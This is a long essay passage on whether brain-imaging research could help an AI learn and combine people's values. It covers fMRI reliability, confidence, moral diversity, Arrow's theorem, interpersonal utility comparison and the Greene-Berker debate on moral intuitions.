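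Other studies do support a role for the dlPFC in decisions like these, but they differ on what that role is. *Activity in dlPFC and its effective connectivity to vmPFC* (2014), from the same group as the original experiment, links the region to how people value delayed rewards. Caltech's *Making the Healthy Choice* (2012) describes an experiment in which control over food choices shifted between value systems in the vmPFC and the dlPFC. The researchers speculated that dieters had not shown this shift because they were more used to self-control.

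*Recruitment of dlPFC during dietary self-regulation predicts the transience of regulatory effects* (2021) also found value signals in the dlPFC. The region seemed to contribute more when the vmPFC kept responding to taste despite the person's goal. Relying on the dlPFC was associated with changes that faded once people stopped trying, whereas one might expect endorsed values to last. In *From attributes to value* (2025), yellow and red frames that indicated a food's healthiness increased dlPFC activity while people judged its price, healthiness and taste. The colours may have reminded some people of goals they endorsed, but they could also have made someone worry about food in a way they would prefer not to.

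### Confidence in one's own valuations

People might be surest of the choices they endorse. De Martino, Fleming and colleagues (*Confidence in value-based choice*, 2013) scanned 20 hungry people as they chose between pairs of snacks and rated how confident they were that they had picked the better one. Participants later bid for each snack, which gave a separate measure of its value. The difference between the two bids accounted for only about 18% of the variation in confidence, but when people felt more confident, they were more likely to have chosen the snack they bid more for.

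De Martino and colleagues explain this with a race model. It works like Zhu and colleagues' model of moral choices, except that each snack has its own total of evidence, and confidence is the gap between the totals when one of them reaches the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 100. If the losing snack's total is 95, the gap is 5 and the person feels unsure. If it is only 40, the gap is 60 and the person feels more confident. Because evidence builds up partly at random, the same two snacks can produce different levels of confidence on different occasions.

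Each pair came up twice, and participants reversed 14.7% of their choices. On the study's scale, their confidence had averaged 211 for choices they later reversed and 340 for choices they repeated. *Explicit representation of confidence informs future value-based decisions* (Folke, Jacobsen et al., 2017) likewise found that people were more likely to change their minds after a less confident choice. Bulley et al. (2022) found the same for choices between sooner and later rewards, and also found that it was easier to make people more patient when they had been less confident. An AI could use low confidence to find the preferences a person is most likely to revise, which would help it extrapolate that person's preferences.

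Confidence has plausible brain measures too. In De Martino and colleagues' study, the vmPFC tracked both confidence and the difference in value, while the rostrolateral prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, tracked only confidence. Shapiro and Grafton (2020), in *Subjective value then confidence in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, offered 28 people combinations of money and painful shocks. The vmPFC tracked the value of an offer when people first considered it, and their confidence when they committed to a decision. Stimulation experiments in *Frontopolar Cortex Interacts With Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex to Causally Guide Metacognition* (2025) suggest that the frontmost part of the brain helps people match their confidence to the strength of their preferences.

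But being sure that you want something is different from approving of wanting it. *Computational characterization of metacognitive ability in subjective decision-making* (2025) points out that researchers have mostly studied confidence in tasks with a correct answer. There is no correct choice of snack, so De Martino and colleagues compared people's choices with their bids, another measure of wanting. *Confidence in Evaluations and Value-Based Decisions Reflects Variation in Experienced Values* reports three preregistered experiments in which people's confidence in an evaluation depended on how much their past experiences had varied. An addict for whom heroin has been equally intense every time may be very confident that he wants it and still wish he didn't.

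Confidence also responds to things that have little to do with endorsement. *Motivational signals disrupt metacognitive signals in the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (2022) found that people felt more confident when they could gain money and less confident when they could lose it, even when the task was equally difficult. The confidence signal in the vmPFC was strong when there was money to gain, but was disrupted when there wasn't. *Social Information Is Integrated into Value and Confidence Judgments* (2017) found that other people's opinions influence both how much we like something and how sure we are that we like it.

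Strong moral conviction is not a sign of good self-knowledge either. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* (2025) reviews a study in which people made decisions about social and political issues. Moral conviction was associated with a stronger brain response, especially in people whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy on a simple perceptual task. Such people also tend to be more dogmatic. An AI that treated intense conviction as endorsement might give the most weight to the people who are worst at noticing their own mistakes.

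### Reasons to doubt self-evaluation

People sometimes defend choices they never made, as in an experiment with switched photographs of faces that Petter Johansson and colleagues published in 2005. Psychologists call this choice blindness. People who have given in to a desire may similarly invent reasons for it, and an AI that asked them afterwards which desires they endorse could mistake those reasons for endorsement.

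A choice between two strangers' faces doesn't matter much, though, and people would probably notice if someone misreported a more important choice, such as whom they married. Morris and colleagues also found that people can describe fairly accurately how they weigh different features when choosing a home. Choice blindness is therefore a reason to ask people more than once, and before they have a decision to defend, but not a reason to ignore their answers.

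Another difficulty arises when people judge which of someone else's desires are authentic. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe reported in 2014 that people tend to locate another person's "true self" in whatever they themselves consider morally good. Suppose a man is attracted to other men but believes that homosexuality is wrong. People who see nothing wrong with homosexuality will tend to think the attraction reveals who he really is, while people who condemn it will tend to think his belief does.

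The designers of an extrapolation procedure could easily make this mistake, putting their own morality into the specification while sincerely believing they had found it in other people. Yudkowsky's example of Fred raises the same suspicion. Most readers will agree that Fred's hatred of Steve does not represent the real Fred, but most also think murder is wrong, and that belief may be shaping their judgment of who the real Fred is.

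### Self-control without endorsement

Suppose Tomas has wanted to dance since he was a child. His father used to mock men who danced, and Tomas still feels ashamed when he walks past a dance studio. He turns down every invitation to dance and wishes he didn't want to. If he thought about where the shame came from and noticed that he admires other men who dance, he would reject the shame and sign up for a class.

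Until then, Tomas may look much like a successful dieter. If the 2009 account is right, his dlPFC might be more active when he refuses, because refusing takes effort. His vmPFC might show a low value for dancing because he expects to be humiliated. He might also be confident in his refusals and never change his mind. He has a second-order desire not to want to dance, so asking him about his desires would not reveal the problem.

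Measuring Tomas's shame directly would not show whether he has anything to be ashamed of. *Human neurocomputational mechanisms of guilt-driven and shame-driven altruistic behavior* (2025) examined how the brain responds to a person's share of the blame, calculated as the harm done divided by the number of people responsible. A part of the cingulate cortex responded more strongly to this share in people who were more inclined to repair harm. Its activity also statistically accounted for part of the link between that inclination and how much they paid in compensation. A similar measure of shame might show how strongly it influences Tomas.

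Extrapolation could even make matters worse. In Fred's case, Yudkowsky reduced the hatred and kept the moral belief that condemned it. An AI that treated Tomas the same way might reduce his desire to dance, keep his belief that men shouldn't dance, and turn him into the person he currently wishes he were. To avoid this, the AI would have to predict that he would give up that wish. Some people hold back from cruelty only because they would be ashamed of it, and on reflection many of them would be glad that they did, so the AI could not just ignore all shame.

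## Differences between people and the problem of combining them

An AI that extrapolated one person's values would need to know about that person, but most brain studies report group averages. Activity in the striatum may rise with the amount of money in every group that researchers scan, and they could still learn little about how much any one member cares about money. Accurate measurements of individuals would also show where they disagree, and the AI would then need a rule for combining their conflicting values.

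### Scanning the same person twice

A good measure of a lasting trait should give much the same result next month as it does today. Psychologists check this with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between people:

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within people)

Suppose a brain response has a variance of 4 between people and 6 between sessions for the same person. The ICC is 4 / 10, or 0.4. If two people's true averages differ by one standard deviation (2 units), a single scan of each will put them in the wrong order about 28% of the time. If the ICC were 0.9, this would happen about 2% of the time.

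The real figures are close to the first case. Elliott, Knodt and colleagues (2020), in *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?*, combined 90 experiments that scanned people more than once during a task. The average ICC was 0.397 in the experiments that reported every value and 0.705 in those that reported only values above some cutoff, so selective reporting had made the method look much more reliable than it was.

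Elliott and colleagues also analysed repeat scans of 65 people on 11 common tasks. In the region each task was meant to activate, the ICC ranged from 0.067 to 0.485, below the recommended minimum of 0.9 for interpreting one person's score. The scanners worked well, since measures of brain structure, such as the average thickness of the cortex, exceeded 0.9.

The main problem is probably the tasks, which researchers designed to produce the same response in everybody. A task that does this very well leaves few differences between people to measure, so low reliability is compatible with solid group findings. vmPFC activity can track value in group after group even if it is a poor way to tell two people apart.

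Most studies compare two conditions, such as judging oneself and judging someone else, and subtracting one score from the other makes the measurement even less reliable. Suppose each condition's score has a variance of 10 between people, of which 8 comes from something the conditions share, 1 is specific to the condition and 1 is noise. The reliability of each score is then 0.9. Subtraction cancels the shared part and leaves a variance of 2 from the specific parts and 2 from noise, so the reliability falls to 0.5. *Reliability of the fMRI-based assessment of self-evaluation* reports a similar pattern in people with internet gaming disorder. Over a year, activity in the separate conditions was fairly reliable, but the difference between judging oneself and judging others, which is the part that might show how people see themselves, was not.

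Better analysis helps only a little. Demidenko, Mumford and Poldrack (2024), in *Impact of analytic decisions on test–retest reliability of individual and group estimates*, analysed a common reward task in 240 different ways in three groups of 60 to 119 people. Even the best method gave a median ICC of only 0.43 to 0.55, depending on the group. Reliability improved most when they compared the cue for a large reward with rest, instead of with a cue for no reward. But seeing a cue and preparing to press a button differs from rest in many ways unrelated to reward, so the more reliable measure is harder to interpret.

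### When the person changes

Some of the variation within people may be real. Mattoni, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precision Imaging for Intraindividual Investigation of the Reward Response*, scanned four people about twice a week, for 44 usable sessions. In a task where participants could win money by reacting quickly, the ICC for the striatum was at most 0.15. With only four people this estimate is very imprecise, but it agrees with larger studies. Measurements within a single run of the task were much more consistent, with two random halves of the trials correlating at 0.61 on average. The scanner apparently picked up a response that was fairly steady for a few minutes but different a few days later.

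Mood and alertness explained part of the change, including 31% of it for one participant on one measure. An AI that scanned this person on a bad day might conclude that money meant little to them. To avoid this, the AI could average scans over many days, or use only scans from days when the person was cheerful and wide awake. Choosing only those days already idealizes the person, and somebody would have to decide that cheerfulness reveals people's values better than gloom does.

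Measures that use the whole pattern of brain activity are more promising. *fMRI can be highly reliable, but it depends on what you measure*, a reply to Elliott and colleagues, reports ICCs above 0.75 over short intervals in eight studies of pain and a study of emotional pictures with more than 300 people. *Complementary benefits of multivariate and hierarchical models* also found stable differences between people in brain responses related to cognitive control by combining pattern analysis with a statistical model of how much each person varies from trial to trial. Some mental processes can therefore be measured reliably in individuals. Pain is a favourable case, though, because an experimenter can apply the same heat to everyone's arm but has no comparable way to standardize a stimulus for loyalty.

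### Linking brains to traits

A reliable measure is useful only if it also predicts something about the person. In *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022) measured how strongly differences between brains correlate with differences in cognitive ability and mental health, using three data sets totaling about 50,000 people. In their main sample of 3,928 children, the median correlation was 0.01, and the largest that replicated in new data was 0.16. A correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation, so using it to predict someone's score would reduce the typical error by about 1%.

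Small studies often report much larger correlations because of chance. With 25 people, about the usual number, sampling error alone can move a correlation by 0.5 in either direction. Marek and colleagues found that significant results from samples of fewer than 500 people replicated only about 5% of the time. With almost 2,000 people in each sample, the replication rate was still only 25%.

Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, agree that studies of single brain features need very large samples, but argue that some other studies don't. They trained a model on connections across the whole brain and tested it on other people. For five of the six characteristics they examined, one of which was age, samples of 75 to 500 people were enough for replicable results. The exact numbers are still disputed. Burns, Fracasso and Rousselet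 (2025), in *Bias in data-driven replicability analysis of univariate brain-wide association studies*, question how researchers estimate replication rates. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, found that better study design can raise those rates.

For value learning, the number of people needed to detect a link matters less than the link's strength. Spisak and colleagues' predictions from brain connections correlated with the actual characteristics at about 0.2 on average. A correlation that weak can be replicable and still be almost useless for learning about one person. None of these studies measured values, which may be easier or harder to predict than intelligence. But questionnaires set a high standard for brain-based predictions to meet, as Morris and colleagues' study of how people choose homes showed.

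### Seventy analyses of one experiment

Researchers can also reach different conclusions from the same scans. In a 2020 study, Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same fMRI data from 108 people who had accepted or rejected gambles. The teams tested nine hypotheses about the vmPFC, the ventral striatum and the amygdala, such as whether vmPFC activity rose with the amount a person could win. No two teams used the same analysis. For five of the hypotheses, between 21% and 37% of teams reported a significant effect.

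The statistical maps behind these answers were much more alike than the answers were. Many of the disagreements arose at the last step, when each team decided what counted as a significant effect in a particular region. An AI could avoid some of these disagreements by keeping the full estimates instead of reducing them to a yes or no. It would still have to choose one of many defensible ways to process the raw data, and Demidenko and colleagues' 240 analyses show how much that choice can affect an individual's results.

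Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017), in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, had already argued that AI researchers should not build on findings about human values that nobody has replicated. They proposed that experts choose "linchpin" results, on which a lot of other research depends, and organize attempts to repeat them. One candidate is the debate over whether emotions are innate programs or whether people largely construct them from social experience. The answer matters for Sarma and Hay's plan to give an AI seven mammalian emotions as a first guess about what people value.

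The mixed results from repeating the dieting study show that the proposal is sensible, but replication mostly tests findings about groups. Even if a hundred laboratories confirmed a difference between two conditions, a scan could still fail to measure where Tomas stands.

### How moral differences appear in the brain

People differ in their moral views, and some of these differences correspond to differences in brain activity. According to moral foundations theory, moral judgments draw on several separate concerns, including care, fairness, loyalty, respect for authority and purity. Liberals tend to give most weight to care and fairness, while conservatives weigh the concerns more evenly. In 2023, Frederic Hopp and colleagues scanned 64 people as they judged short descriptions of violations of each kind. Compared with breaches of social convention, all the moral violations produced more activity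 in areas involved in thinking about other minds. Each kind of violation also produced its own pattern across the cortex, and the responses varied with the participant's politics.

This is good evidence that political disagreement involves more than people using different words for the same reaction. It is less useful for resolving the disagreement. If a conservative's brain responds more strongly than a liberal's to disrespect for a parent, the scans would look the same whether the conservative is noticing a wrong that the liberal misses or the liberal has outgrown a prejudice that the conservative still has.

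*Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences* (Zoh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied a disagreement that is easier to quantify. In the study, 68 people in South Korea chose how to divide pain between one person and a group of three or four. The pain came from keeping a hand in very cold water (a cold-pressor test), and participants were meant to believe their choices would have real consequences. A typical choice might be between 60 seconds for one person and 30 seconds for each of four people. The first option causes less total pain (60 seconds instead of 120), while the second protects the person who would suffer most. Zoh and colleagues call the second option Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society gives priority to its worst-off members.

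Participants chose the Rawlsian option 59% of the time. To spare the one person, they imposed an average of 68 extra seconds of pain in total. In a simplified version of the researchers' model, the case for the Rawlsian option is

*S* = *α* × (60 − 30) − (1 − *α*) × (120 − 60)

where *α* is the weight a person gives to the worst-off individual. If *α* is 0.5, *S* is −15 and the person minimizes the total. If *α* is 0.95, which was the average, *S* is 25.5 and they protect the individual.

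The full model has a second parameter, *φ*, for how much more or less pain a participant thinks it is acceptable for one person to bear. Participants were fairly similar in *α* but differed widely in *φ*, and the two were not significantly correlated. So two people can both prioritize the worst-off person and still disagree about when that person's burden becomes unfair.

Zoh and colleagues looked for *φ* in the brain by comparing the 52 people with usable scans in pairs, 1,326 in all. For each pair, they measured how similar the two values of *φ* were, and how similarly the two brains responded to the amount of pain assigned to the single person. In the caudate (part of the striatum) and the cingulate cortex, people with more similar thresholds had more similar response patterns, even after the researchers allowed for similarity in *α*. Each person belongs to 51 pairs, so the pairs contain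 much less information than 1,326 separate people would. Zoh and colleagues note that they had not fixed the sample size in advance, and that people in other cultures might choose differently.

This method can find people who respond alike without assuming that everyone's brain should work the same way. But similarity between two brains does not show whether their shared threshold is good. An AI could average the thresholds instead. If half of a population would let one person bear 20 seconds more than the others and half would insist on 20 seconds less, the average threshold is zero, which nobody in the population holds.

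### Groups, cultures and psychopathy

The philosopher Geoffrey Holtzman's *Neuromoral Diversity* (2017) collects many other differences and argues against looking for a single "moral brain". In one study, a frontal area was more active in Americans during personal dilemmas, such as the footbridge, than during impersonal ones. This matched what Greene's group had found, but Koreans did not show the difference. In another study, electrical stimulation of the lower prefrontal cortex changed women's judgments about harming one person to help others, but not men's. People who are more sensitive to injustice also had different activity in the right TPJ when they watched others behave well or badly.

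These studies are weaker evidence of group differences than they may seem, because an effect that is significant in one group and not in another does not prove that the groups differ. The second group may have had noisier data. Small brain studies rarely replicate, so some of the reported differences are probably not real. Still, most early research on moral judgment used Western students, and an AI that treated their brains as typical of all humans would be guessing about everyone else.

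Psychopathy is a more extreme case. People with strong psychopathic traits tend to lack empathy and guilt. In 2009, Andrea Glenn and colleagues reported that among 17 people, those with stronger psychopathic traits had less activity in the amygdala during emotional moral dilemmas. In 2010, Maaike Cima and colleagues found that psychopathic offenders judged such dilemmas much as other people did. Holtzman describes research in which male psychopaths had normal activity in the right TPJ when viewing pictures of moral transgressions, while female psychopaths had less than usual.

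If these results are right, some psychopaths know what other people consider wrong but feel little reluctance to do it. An AI that learned values from their answers would miss this indifference, but one that learned from their brains might detect it. The second AI would then have to decide whether to give the indifference the same weight as other people's compassion or correct it as if it were a kind of blindness.

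### Choosing one brain as the standard

To correct some people, the AI needs a standard that the others meet, and it might use the typical brain. Psychopaths would then count as deviant, but so would unusually kind people. In 2014, Abigail Marsh and colleagues studied people who had donated a kidney to a stranger and found that, on average, their right amygdala was larger than other people's and responded more strongly to frightened faces. If the AI moved everyone towards the average, it would make the psychopaths more caring and the donors less so. Most people would welcome the first change and regret the second, for a reason that doesn't depend on how common each kind of brain is.

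Health is a more appealing standard, but healthy people's moral judgments are not necessarily better. Patients with vmPFC damage approve of some harms more readily than other people do, and it seems reasonable not to model humanity's values on an injury. Yet doctors call the damage an injury because it ruins people's relationships and plans, not because it leads to false answers about the footbridge dilemma. A healthy person may be cruel, and someone with depression may see other people's suffering more clearly than their cheerful neighbours do.

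The AI could also study people whom others admire, such as the kidney donors, and use their brains as a model. This might reveal how compassion works, but it can't supply the standard, because the researchers would have to choose whom to admire before scanning anyone.

A less ambitious plan is to hold people to their own standards. Anthony, the sociopath who wishes he cared about others, could get the compassion he wants without anyone declaring his brain defective. But a contented psychopath doesn't wish for compassion, and Zoh and colleagues' participants could presumably have defended quite different thresholds with equal sincerity. This plan leaves these disagreements in place, so the AI has to combine people's values as they are.

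### Arrow's theorem

Combining people is difficult even when each of them is perfectly consistent. Suppose that three people rank three options as follows:

- The first prefers X to Y and Y to Z.
- The second prefers Y to Z and Z to X.
- The third prefers Z to X and X to Y.

Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, like those of the person choosing a pizza topping. Extrapolation might remove such cycles from every individual's preferences and still leave one in the group's.

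The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this is not just a fault of majority voting. His theorem concerns any rule that turns people's rankings of at least three options into a single consistent ranking for the group, whatever the individual rankings happen to be. No such rule can satisfy all three of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y.
- The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how each person ranks X and Y, and not on their opinion of other options.
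- No single person's preferences always decide the group's ranking.

The theorem could be avoided if people's rankings were less varied. For example, majority voting would not produce cycles if everyone agreed that the options lie on a line, say from least to most public spending, and each person preferred options closer to their own favourite. Yudkowsky hoped that people's values would grow closer as they learned more and "grew up farther together", which could reduce the variety enough to prevent cycles. But nobody knows how much disagreement would remain, and Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog in 2011, considered a case in which people come to share the same beliefs and still want different things.

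### Firing rates as a common unit

Muehlhauser's solution in that post was to use cardinal measures of preference instead of ordinal rankings. An ordinal ranking records only that someone prefers X to Y, while a cardinal measure also records by how much. Some economists had avoided cardinal measures because they thought utility has no natural unit. Muehlhauser replied that neuroscientists had found one, "action potentials per second", the rate at which neurons fire. He argued that an AI could use preferences measured in this unit to build a utility function for the group that met conditions like Arrow's.

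Suppose researchers record from the neurons that encode value in two people, Ann and Ben. Ann's neurons fire at 40 spikes per second for X and 20 for Y. Ben's fire at 12 for X and 30 for Y. The AI adds the rates, and X wins by 52 to 50. This method meets all three conditions. An option that everyone values more always has the higher total, the totals for X and Y do not depend on anyone's rate for Z, and neither Ann nor Ben is a dictator.

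Now suppose that Ben's neurons fire twice as fast for everything. His rates are 24 for X and 60 for Y, so Y wins by 80 to 64. The group's decision has changed, even though Ben still prefers Y to X, makes the same choices between gambles, and trades one good for another at the same rate.

Whether his new rates should count depends on whether a spike in Ben's brain represents the same amount of value as a spike in Ann's. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that without comparisons between people, cardinal utilities do not escape Arrow's theorem. If nobody can compare Ann's units with Ben's, then multiplying all of Ben's numbers by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the preferences they describe, so it should not change the group's ranking. But rescaling can turn Ben's 12 and 30 into any other pair of numbers in the same order, such as 0 and 1 or 0 and 1,000.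 The AI can therefore use only the fact that Ben prefers Y to X. It could learn more by comparing the gap between X and Y with the gap between Y and Z, but the second condition rules out using Z. The same is true of any two options, so the AI has only rankings to work with, and Arrow's theorem applies again.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist, raised a related objection in the comments on the post. He pointed out that economists already use cardinal utilities, following von Neumann and Morgenstern. Each person's preferences correspond to an infinite family of utility functions that differ only in scale and zero point, and there is no obvious way to combine two people's families. A brain may use one member of its family internally, but Wei Dai thought it "morally indefensible" to give people more or less weight for that reason. Muehlhauser replied that he did not know how to solve this problem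 and that it was beyond the scope of his post, which was about Arrow's theorem. But Sen's result suggests that the two problems are connected.

### Whether any comparison is possible

Ben's neurons may fire faster because he cares more, but testing this would require another measure of how much he cares, on a scale he shares with Ann. His choices cannot provide one, for the reason just given, and neither can asking him to rate his feelings out of ten, since his seven may be Ann's four. Firing rates also depend on which cells the researchers record from and, if neurons adjust to the range of options on offer, on what else Ben was considering.

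Yet people regularly compare their experiences with those of others, often with good reason. Hardly anyone doubts that a broken leg hurts one person more than a stubbed toe hurts another. Human brains are similarly built, so similar activity is some evidence of similar experience, and the more reliable pain decoders could strengthen that evidence.

Even a rough comparison would settle many cases. If the AI multiplies Ben's original rates by *c* before adding them to Ann's, Y wins when

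20 + 30*c* > 40 + 12*c*

This is true whenever *c* is greater than about 1.11, so a small error in the exchange rate could reverse the result. Suppose instead that Y would save Ben's life and that his rate for it is 300, setting aside the limits on how fast neurons can fire. Y then wins whenever *c* is greater than about 0.07. The AI could be wrong about the exchange rate by a factor of 14 and still make the right choice. Sen called this kind of limited knowledge partial comparability. Brain data could help if it narrowed the plausible range of *c*, though someone would first have to argue that the brain measure tracks what matters morally.

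Measuring strength in the brain has another danger. A commenter called roystgnr imagined a person who modifies his own mind so that

new *u* = 100 × old *u*

His choices stay the same, but he now counts a hundred times as much in any total. If people knew that an AI counted spikes, they would have a reason to make such changes. Another commenter raised Robert Nozick's example of the utility monster, a being that gets so much more out of everything than anyone else that a utilitarian would have to give it whatever it wants. A rule against tampering would not stop the monster, because it has not tampered with anything.

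The AI could prevent both by putting everyone on the same range, with 0 for a person's worst option and 1 for their best. Ann and Ben then tie if X and Y are the only options. If there is a third option, Z, with a rate of 0 for Ann and 12 for Ben, Ann's values for X and Y are 1 and 0.5, Ben's are 0 and 1, and Y wins by 1.5 to 1. If Z instead has a rate of 20 for Ann and 0 for Ben, Ann's values are 1 and 0, Ben's are 0.4 and 1, and X wins by 1.4 to 1. Z is nobody's first choice in either case, but changing its rates changes whether X or Y wins, which breaks Arrow's second condition. Equal ranges also give someone who finds all the options about equally good as much influence as someone whose life depends on the outcome.

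### People disagree about the rule as well

Adding up values is itself a moral position. Zoh and colleagues' participants mostly preferred to protect the worst-off person, even when this increased the total harm. An AI that followed their example would compare the options by the lower of their two rates and choose the option where that lower rate was higher. The table shows what each rule recommends for Ann and Ben.

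| Rule | Ben's rates | X | Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | Original | 52 | 50 | X |
| Highest total | Doubled | 64 | 80 | Y |
| Best result for the worst-off | Original | 12 | 20 | Y |
| Best result for the worst-off | Doubled | 24 | 20 | X |

The two rules disagree whichever set of rates the AI uses, and doubling Ben's rates reverses the result of each rule. With a reliable scan and a common unit, the AI would know which pair of rows to use, but it would still have to choose a rule. It could ask people which rule they would accept on reflection. Judging by the Korean study, they would give different answers, and the AI would need a rule for combining those too.

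## Whether the source of a moral judgment shows if it can be trusted

An AI would have fewer conflicting values to combine if it could discount moral judgments that come from unreliable processes, as a court gives less weight to a witness who saw the crime in poor light. Joshua Greene and the philosopher Peter Singer have argued that psychology and neuroscience show that some moral intuitions (judgments that seem right without conscious argument) come from unreliable processes.

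Philosophers often use intuitions to test moral theories. If a theory implies that you should push the stranger off the footbridge, many count that against it. Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, objects that it is unclear why such intuitions should carry any weight if they are left over from our evolutionary history.

### The argument from irrelevant features

Singer's argument about the trolley dilemmas has roughly these steps:

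1. For most of our evolutionary history, people could attack each other only at close range, for example by hitting, pushing or strangling.
2. People therefore evolved immediate emotional responses to close-range violence, and the thought of pushing the stranger sets them off.
3. Hitting a switch is too new a way of killing to set them off, so people judge it more leniently.
4. It makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was already possible a million years ago.
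5. Therefore, people's different responses are no reason to think that pushing is worse than hitting the switch.

The first three premises are empirical, and the fourth is a moral judgment.

In a 2008 essay, Greene drew a broader conclusion about deontological philosophy. He imagined a woman, Alice, who says she chooses partners for their wit and kindness. In fact she likes all her dates who are over six foot four and none who are shorter, so her explanations are rationalizations. Greene thought that philosophers who appeal to rights to defend the refusal to push are in much the same position, because their judgment really depends on whether the harm is "up close and personal".

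In *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, Berker (2009) stated the two writers' main argument in a single form. The argument contrasts deontological intuitions with consequentialist ones, in which people judge acts only by their results, as utilitarians do.

1. The emotional process behind deontological intuitions responds to whether a dilemma is personal. (Empirical)
2. Whether a dilemma is personal is morally irrelevant. (Normative)
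3. So the process behind deontological intuitions responds to something morally irrelevant.
4. So deontological intuitions, unlike consequentialist ones, have no genuine normative force.

Greene later called this a fair summary, though he preferred to conclude only that the findings cast doubt on deontological judgments but not on consequentialist ones.

### Berker's dilemma

Berker thinks anyone who draws moral conclusions from this research faces a dilemma. They can infer that an intuition is untrustworthy because it is emotional or evolved, which he considers a bad inference. Or they can argue that the intuition responds to features that don't matter morally, but then they are relying on a moral judgment about which features matter, and the neuroscience contributes nothing.

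Berker discusses three versions of the bad inference. The crudest is that deontological intuitions are unreliable because they come from emotion. This version needs a reason to think that emotions are worse guides than reasoning, but many philosophers believe that emotions help us see what is right.

A more careful version of the argument treats emotional responses as heuristics, rules of thumb that sometimes go wrong. Psychologists can show that heuristics about probability lead people to mistakes because the right answers can be calculated. Ethics has no agreed set of right answers to check against, so a researcher who calls the refusal to push a mistake has already taken a side in the moral dispute.

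The last version appeals to evolution, but the abilities behind consequentialist judgments also evolved, as did those people use for mathematics and science. If an evolutionary origin were enough to discredit a judgment, it would also discredit the research.

The argument from irrelevant features avoids these mistakes, but Berker points out that it would be just as convincing without the word "emotional" in its premises. It would also work if a single process produced both kinds of intuition. The argument depends only on which features people respond to and whether those features are relevant, and a brain scan does not settle either question.

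He also doubts that the argument favours consequentialism. A deontologist could reply that consequentialist thinking ignores something that matters, such as the fact that people are separate individuals and not containers for well-being. The two sides would then be back to their original disagreement.

Berker does allow neuroscience an indirect role. If a brain region active during deontological judgments also helps people distinguish deliberate from accidental acts in nonmoral tasks, researchers might check whether the same distinction explains the moral judgments. He compares the neuroscience to a friend's suggestion that a theorem might help with a proof. The suggestion may be very useful, but it is not part of the proof.

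He thinks this would be true even in the best case for neuroscience. Suppose that the brain area that becomes active when people affirm the consequent, the mistake that Poldrack identified in reverse inference, also becomes active when they judge that killing babies is wrong. Nobody would conclude that killing babies is fine. They would look for a confusion in the moral judgment itself, and if they found one, that would be the reason to reject the judgment.

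### What the experiments add

In *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, Greene (2010) agrees that no moral conclusion follows from scientific findings alone, but he denies that this makes the findings useless. Suppose research shows that the defendant's race influences juries in death-penalty cases. If we add the moral premise that race should not influence them, it follows that some of their decisions are unfair. The moral premise is essential, but so is the research, especially for someone who was sure that race would never influence local juries.

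Greene has similar evidence about the footbridge dilemma. In a 2009 experiment, he and his colleagues asked separate groups about four ways of getting the stranger onto the tracks.

| What the person on the footbridge does | Share who found it acceptable |
|---|---|
| Pushes the stranger by hand | 31% |
| Pushes the stranger with a pole | 33% |
| Opens a trapdoor with a switch next to the stranger | 59% |
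| Opens the trapdoor with a switch somewhere else | 63% |

Participants' judgments depended on personal force, which is roughly whether the agent's own muscles push the victim. Touching the victim and distance made no significant difference. Berker had objected that participants who doubted the plan would work were more likely to condemn it. Greene replies that his group had measured these doubts, and that allowing for them reduced the difference between the standard switch and footbridge cases by only about 10%.

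This is a good answer to half of Berker's dilemma. Nobody could have worked out without experiments that using a trapdoor would nearly double approval while using a pole would barely change it. Greene still needs the premise that personal force is morally irrelevant, but hardly any deontologist would deny it. He also accepts that the argument doesn't depend on brain scans. They support his dual-process theory, but other kinds of evidence could support it without them.

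However, the experiment does not show which judgment is wrong. According to *Neurons and normativity* (Dale, 2020), Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell argued in 2012 that people may be too sensitive to force when they refuse to push, or not sensitive enough to the harm when they approve of the switch. On this view, experiments can undermine a distinction people draw between two cases without showing how to judge either one. Greene acknowledged this in 2014.

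In his notes, Greene argued that consequentialist reasoning cannot be at fault, because it depends only on the number of deaths and not on personal force. But a method can exclude one irrelevant feature and still be unreliable. Always choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet would exclude personal force too. Greene admits that deontological thinking could be broadly right and our intuitions just an imperfect version of it.

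In the same experiments, people also responded to whether the victim was harmed as a means or as a side effect, a distinction many philosophers consider important. This weakens the comparison with Alice, because she is wrong about what attracts her, while deontologists seem to be at least partly right about what influences their judgments.

In *On the normative insignificance of neuroscience and dual-process theory*, Königs (2018) considered Greene's newer arguments and still sided with Berker, concluding that these arguments do not show how the dual-process theory could advance moral theory. That seems right about the theory, but experiments that identify what people respond to are still valuable.

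### Unfamiliar problems

Greene (2014), in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, added an argument that doesn't require a list of irrelevant features. He compares the moral brain to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are quick and work well for the situations they were designed for, such as portraits. Manual mode is slower but can deal with new ones. The argument runs:

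1. When people face unfamiliar moral problems, they should rely less on automatic emotional responses and more on conscious reasoning. (Normative)
2. Many important moral problems are unfamiliar. (Empirical)
3. Deontological judgments come mainly from automatic responses, and consequentialist judgments mainly from conscious reasoning. (Empirical)
4. So when people face these problems, they should trust consequentialist judgments more.

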